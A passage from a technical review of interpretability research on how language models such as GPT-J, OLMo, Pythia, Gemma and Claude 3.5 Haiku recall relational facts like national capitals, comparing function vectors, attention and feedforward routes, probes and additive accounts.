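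Relations whose arguments and answers occurred together more often had better maps, with a correlation of 0.82. The frequency of the arguments alone (0.66) or the answers alone (0.59) predicted map quality less well. Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time, on average, once a relation had between 1,000 and 2,000 co-occurrences per pair for GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, or about 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo.

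This is also a correlation across relations, but tests at eight stages of OLMo's training strengthen it. Relations with frequent pairs already had good maps after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the total. So the quality of a map depends much more on how often the pairs have appeared in training than on how long the model has trained overall.

A model can know facts without arranging them in this simple way. The larger OLMo named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time after five examples, but edits based on the map succeeded only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average. The team doesn't know how the model recalls these facts. During training, edits can also succeed more often than the model answers correctly. At one stage, edits for foods and their countries of origin worked 65% of the time, while the model answered 42% of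 the questions correctly.

These results concern affine maps, so they don't show whether frequent pairs also make a constant vector sufficient. They lend some support to the suggestion that the transplant failed for many capitals because the countries are rare in the training text. However, the thresholds are averages over whole relations, and within the capitals task the counts must differ greatly between France and Tuvalu. A direct test would sort the countries by how often each occurs together with its capital and compare how often the transplant succeeds. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so the test would need a model with public data, such as GPT-J or OLMo.

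## What attention contributes, and other routes to the same answer

A late feedforward layer that adds a "capital of" vector to the residual stream needs the relation and the country to come from elsewhere. Attention has to bring the relation to the end of the prompt, because the layer shouldn't push towards "Warsaw" when the question is about Poland's currency. The constant-vector account requires attention to bring only the country as well, but attention might bring "Warsaw" itself, which earlier layers could have retrieved at the word "Poland". The feedforward layer would then have little left to do. This is a serious possibility, because Yu's team found an attention head in Pythia-1.4B that favours memorised capitals.

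### Function vectors

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a four-step method for extracting the relation from a few attention heads. Each prompt contains only pairs, such as France and Paris, followed by a country without its capital. The prompts don't state the relation, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

1. For each head, average its output at the last position over many prompts for one task. Call this average $\bar{a}_h^t$ for head $h$ and task $t$.
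2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the pairs no longer share a relation.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt with one head's output replaced by $\bar{a}_h^t$, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average these rises over all tasks, keep the set $A$ of heads with the largest ones, and add up their averages for the task at hand:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h^t$$

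The team kept ten of GPT-J's 448 heads, mostly in the early and middle layers. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The team used the same ten heads for every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. To test the vector, the team gave GPT-J a single country without examples and added $v_t$ to the stream.

The table compares these function vectors with the update vectors of Merullo and colleagues.

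| | Update vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One feedforward output on one prompt | Average outputs of ten attention heads on many prompts |
| Model | GPT2-Medium, 24 layers | GPT-J, 28 layers |
| Use | Replaces feedforward outputs in layers 18–23 | Added to the stream once, at layer 9 |
| Works best in | Late layers | Early and middle layers |
| Capitals correct | 21.3% | 83.2% |
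| Capitalised words correct | 53.5% | 70.5% |
| Past tenses correct | 7.8% | 19.7% |

The percentages can't be compared fairly, because the function vector results cover only items that GPT-J gets right after ten examples, while the update vector results cover all items and come from nonsense prompts that favour the argument. Still, the past tense comes last in both columns.

The choice of heads matters. Adding the function vectors raised accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding the whole residual stream, averaged over the prompts, raised it only to 9.5%.

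Function vectors have only a weak effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger a computation in the layers that follow. If so, the two kinds of vector could be two stages of one process, in which attention brings "capital of" to the last position and late feedforward layers respond with something like $o_{19}$. Neither paper tests this, but one could add a function vector for capitals to a nonsense prompt in GPT2-Medium and check whether the output of feedforward layer 19 moves towards $o_{19}$. GPT-J would be a poor model for this test because update vectors for capitals barely worked there, and its function vector may act largely through other components.

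### What a function vector contains

When decoded, the function vector for capitals favours "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". To test whether the vector only promotes such words, the team built substitute vectors for this and two other tasks, each favouring the same top 100 tokens as the original in the same proportions. The substitute for capitals gave 58.1% correct answers, compared with 5.7% for capitalisation and 4.4% for the past tense. Promoting capitals in general may therefore account for much of the original vector's effect, but the same method fails for the other two tasks.

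The evidence is noisy. Matching the scores of all 50,000 tokens should determine the vector almost completely, apart from its length, but it gave only 29.0% for capitals. Both results for capitals also varied by more than 15 percentage points between runs.

Another experiment suggests that choosing the argument and applying the relation are partly separate. The team extracted vectors for three tasks on lists of countries: repeat the first country, repeat the last one, and name the capital of the first one. They then computed

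$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{first capital}} + v_{\text{last copy}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

With this sum, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when given ten examples of the task and 15% with a vector extracted from such examples. The sum did much worse on other tasks, reaching 29% for the past tense of the last verb, where ten examples gave 89%. For capitals, at least, the result fits the idea that the network can use one mechanism to bring a country to the last position and another to apply "capital of".

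### How several examples become one relation

A function vector shows that the relation arrives, but not how the model gets it from the examples. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how this happens in Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google. They cut the link from one position to a later one by replacing, in every layer and head, what attention reads from the earlier position with vectors from a prompt of random words. Then they looked for the smallest set of links that keeps the model accurate.

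The first candidate treats every example separately. Information flows from each country to its capital, from each capital to the last position, and from the new country to the last position. The second candidate adds links between examples. These run from each country and capital to the next or, for capitalisation, from each answer to all later answers. The table shows percentage accuracy after ten examples.

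| Task | 2B, all links | 2B, examples separate | 2B, examples linked | 27B, all links | 27B, examples separate | 27B, examples linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 88 | 41 | 80 | 89 | 80 | 89 |
| Capitalisation | 99 | 55 | 97 | 100 | 34 | 90 |
| Past tense | 99 | 93 | 94 | 100 | 88 | 98 |

The small model needs the links between examples for both the capitals and capitalisation tasks. In the 27-billion-parameter version, these links matter much less for capitals but even more for capitalisation. Each test set has only 100 items, so differences of a few points mean little.

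Links between examples matter more when single examples are ambiguous. The team replaced seven of the ten verbs with verbs like "put", whose past tense looks the same as the present. The model still got 95% right with all links, but only 56% with separate examples.

To find out what the links carry, Bakalova and colleagues fed them vectors from other prompts. The links from the example answers to the last position still worked when the vectors came from examples about other countries, but failed when the examples contained wrong pairs, such as France with London. These links therefore carry the relation rather than particular words. The links between examples mainly carried the type of word, for instance that the answers are cities. The heads that score highest by the function vector method mostly belong to the links from the example answers to the last position.

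Without the links from the example answers, the model lacked the relation and often repeated the word in the question or copied another word from the prompt. We would expect this repetition if attention delivers "Poland" by default and something else converts it. When the links carried cities in wrong pairs, the model often gave a wrong city.

These circuits explain less about the original prompts, which contain one worked example. On those prompts, Gemma-2 2B named 80% of capitals correctly, but the linked circuit reached only 46%. The circuits also cover only attention. The study left all feedforward layers running and didn't interpret them, so it doesn't show what turns the relation and the country into a capital.

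### Reading the relation with a probe

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) compared how well attention and feedforward vectors reveal the relation. They had three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model fill in the names blanked out of a sentence, and recorded each model's internal vectors just before it wrote the second name. They then used five examples of each of five relations to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the relations apart. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

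The outputs of the separate attention heads gave accuracies of 89.7–91.1%. When the researchers passed the same contributions through the feedforward layer, they got 88.4–90.9%. The attention outputs were more accurate in all four models, but by no more than 1.2 percentage points. The two sets of figures aren't independent, because the feedforward results come from the attention outputs. Without the split by head, the feedforward activations did better in two of the four models.

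Like early decoding, a probe shows that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Popovič and Färber make a similar point about their attribution scores, which explain the probe's decision rather than the language model's computation.

### Retrieving the answer at the subject's position

The rival account of factual recall appeared in April 2023, a month before the vector-arithmetic paper. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how GPT-J and the largest GPT-2 complete about 1,200 statements each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct answer is "Apple". The study kept only statements that the model completed correctly, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

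In their account, early feedforward layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token before the model processes the rest of the question. Information about the relation then moves to the last position, and later attention layers use it to extract the right fact, such as "Warsaw", from the subject's vector.

To measure enrichment, the team decoded the subject's vector at each layer and counted how many of the top 50 tokens also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share approached 50% in the upper layers, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's raw embeddings in GPT-2. Removing ten consecutive early feedforward layers at the subject's position cut the share by about 88%. Removing attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

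Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in a window of middle or upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the words that state the relation reduced the probability by 35–45%, and the critical layers were earlier. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does.

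To study how the model extracts the answer, Geva and colleagues decoded the output of each attention and feedforward layer at the last position. In GPT-2, the top token of at least one attention output matched the model's answer for 68.2% of the statements, compared with 31.3% for feedforward outputs. In about a tenth of cases, a feedforward layer produced the answer when no attention layer had. The answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000, so attention wasn't simply copying a token that already stood out.

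This way of counting works against the constant-vector account, because it includes a feedforward output only if the answer is the top token when that output is decoded alone. The output that put the capital ahead of the country in GPT-2 small would fail that test. So the 31.3% measures how often feedforward layers write the specific answer, not how often they are needed to produce it.

### When the model would need the late route

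Merullo and colleagues write that it is unclear how and when the two mechanisms interact. In an appendix, they speculate that if enrichment isn't possible, the attention heads can only copy the plain name of the subject. The model would then have to apply the relation after copying, and the country would appear in the prediction before its capital.

Enrichment does seem to happen for capitals. Hernandez's and Rohweder's teams could read many capitals from the stream at a country's name, though in larger models than GPT2-Medium. In GPT-2 small, both routes operate on the same prompts, with head L10H0 copying the country and L9H8 writing some capitals. The amount of enrichment could vary from country to country, so it may be wrong to ask only whether enrichment is possible.

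Geva and colleagues fed later attention layers the subject's vectors from an early layer, as if enrichment had stopped there. Attention then extracted the answer up to 50% less often. The same change at other positions had a weaker effect. They didn't record whether feedforward layers at the last position supplied the answer instead, but their method could be used to test this.

One could test the suggestion by repeating this on the capitals prompts in GPT2-Medium. For every country that the model normally answers correctly, one would give later attention layers a vector from an early layer at the country's name. One would then decode the last position after each layer and measure how strongly each feedforward output pushes the prediction from the country towards the capital.

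If the suggestion is right, the country should rank higher in the model's predictions, the late feedforward layers should account for more of the switch from country to capital, and the model should still predict many capitals correctly. If it starts to predict the wrong capitals instead, the late layers only favor capitals in general and depend on enrichment for the right one. That would agree with the earlier calculation that a constant vector can't determine the right capital by itself.

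A simpler check, without any intervention, would be to rank the countries by how clearly their capitals show up at the position of the country's name, and see whether the crossover at the end of the prompt is weaker for the highest-ranked countries.

### Partial contributions that add up

A model may use both routes at once. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) argue that several components each push towards the right answer for different reasons, and that only their sum is reliable. They studied Pythia-2.8b on 106 prompts covering ten relations, including "Fact: England has the capital city of".

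The paper measures each component's direct contribution to every token's score. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so the paper also separates what each head takes from the subject ("England") from what it takes from the words that state the relation. It classifies a head by one of these two sources when that source contributes more than ten times as much as the other.

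- Subject heads write facts about the subject whatever the question is. One of them promotes "basketball" even when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.
- Relation heads raise many possible answers, such as London, Paris, Delhi and Madrid, and don't favour the right one.
- Mixed heads take substantial contributions from both.

Feedforward layers at the last position behave much like the relation heads. They boost many possible answers without favouring the right one, and the pattern varies little from subject to subject. This result comes from another model and covers a range of relations, so it is good independent support for an update that depends little on the argument. However, the detailed breakdown by subject is for sports, not capitals.

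The team also removed each group's direct contribution to the final scores. The table converts the average loss they reported on the ten capital prompts into a typical probability for the right answer (the geometric mean, assuming the loss uses natural logarithms).

| Direct contribution removed | Increase in loss | Typical probability of the capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24% |
| Subject heads | 67% | 9% |
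| Mixed heads | 91% | 7% |
| Relation heads | 206% | 1.3% |
| Feedforward layers | 223% | 1.1% |

For capitals, then, the feedforward layers and the relation heads matter most. Over the whole data set, the four groups contribute more evenly: feedforward layers supply 30% of the right answer's score, mixed heads 27%, relation heads 24% and subject heads 18%. These percentages exclude several components that work against the answer.

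Attention heads can also make a contribution that stays the same across subjects. Chughtai and colleagues transplanted the outputs of the five most important relation heads between prompts about different athletes, and on average the model did no worse at naming the sport. But in the larger Pythia-6.9b, one relation head favoured the correct sport. When they stopped the relation words from attending to the subject, that head promoted the same sports for every athlete. Larger models may therefore separate subject and relation less cleanly.

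### What a pure sum cannot do

In its simplest form, the additive account gives each word $w$ the score

$$s_w = f_{\text{subject}}(w) + g_{\text{relation}}(w)$$

This works for capitals. Facts about Poland raise "Warsaw", "Polish" and "Kraków", the relation raises every capital, and only "Warsaw" gets both.

It can't work for every set of questions. Suppose Anna comes from France and lives in Canada, while Ben comes from Canada and lives in France. Write $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ for how much each part favours France over Canada. The right answers about Anna require

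$$\Delta f_{\text{Anna}} + \Delta g_{\text{origin}} > 0 > \Delta f_{\text{Anna}} + \Delta g_{\text{residence}}$$

so $\Delta g_{\text{origin}} > \Delta g_{\text{residence}}$. The answers about Ben require the opposite. To get all four right, the relation has to influence what the model reads from the subject.

Attention in Pythia-2.8b does allow some of this. One subject head attends more strongly to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city, but the team found only a handful of such cases. The extraction step in Geva's account is more selective, since it uses the relation to pick one fact. The problem never arises with capitals, because no two countries share the same pair of cities with the roles reversed. Capitals are therefore a favourable case for addition, so success on them is weak evidence that addition would work on questions like those about Anna and Ben.

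### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it the Dallas question, which other researchers later put to Llama 3.1 and Gemma-3-4B. To trace the answer, they replaced the feedforward layers with a trained substitute that has 30 million units, called features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They then computed how strongly the active features influenced one another and the output.

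The resulting graph has two branches. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group the team labelled "say a capital", which promotes capitals in general. Both branches lead to features that promote "Austin". Another path from Dallas bypasses Texas.

The team tested the graph on the original model by pushing groups of features below zero. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that weren't US states needed a stronger push.

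Like the constant vector in GPT2-Medium, the "say a capital" group promotes capitals without specifying one. This is the best evidence that the division between argument and relation also exists in a commercial model. In the constant-vector account, "Austin" would win only because its score gets both contributions. In Haiku's graph, the two branches also activate features specific to "Austin", which look more like an entry in a lookup table. The operation may therefore be additive in its inputs and still store something for each answer.

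Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from the successes. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model as fixed, so it can trace what the features do with the information attention delivers, but not why attention reads from one word rather than another.
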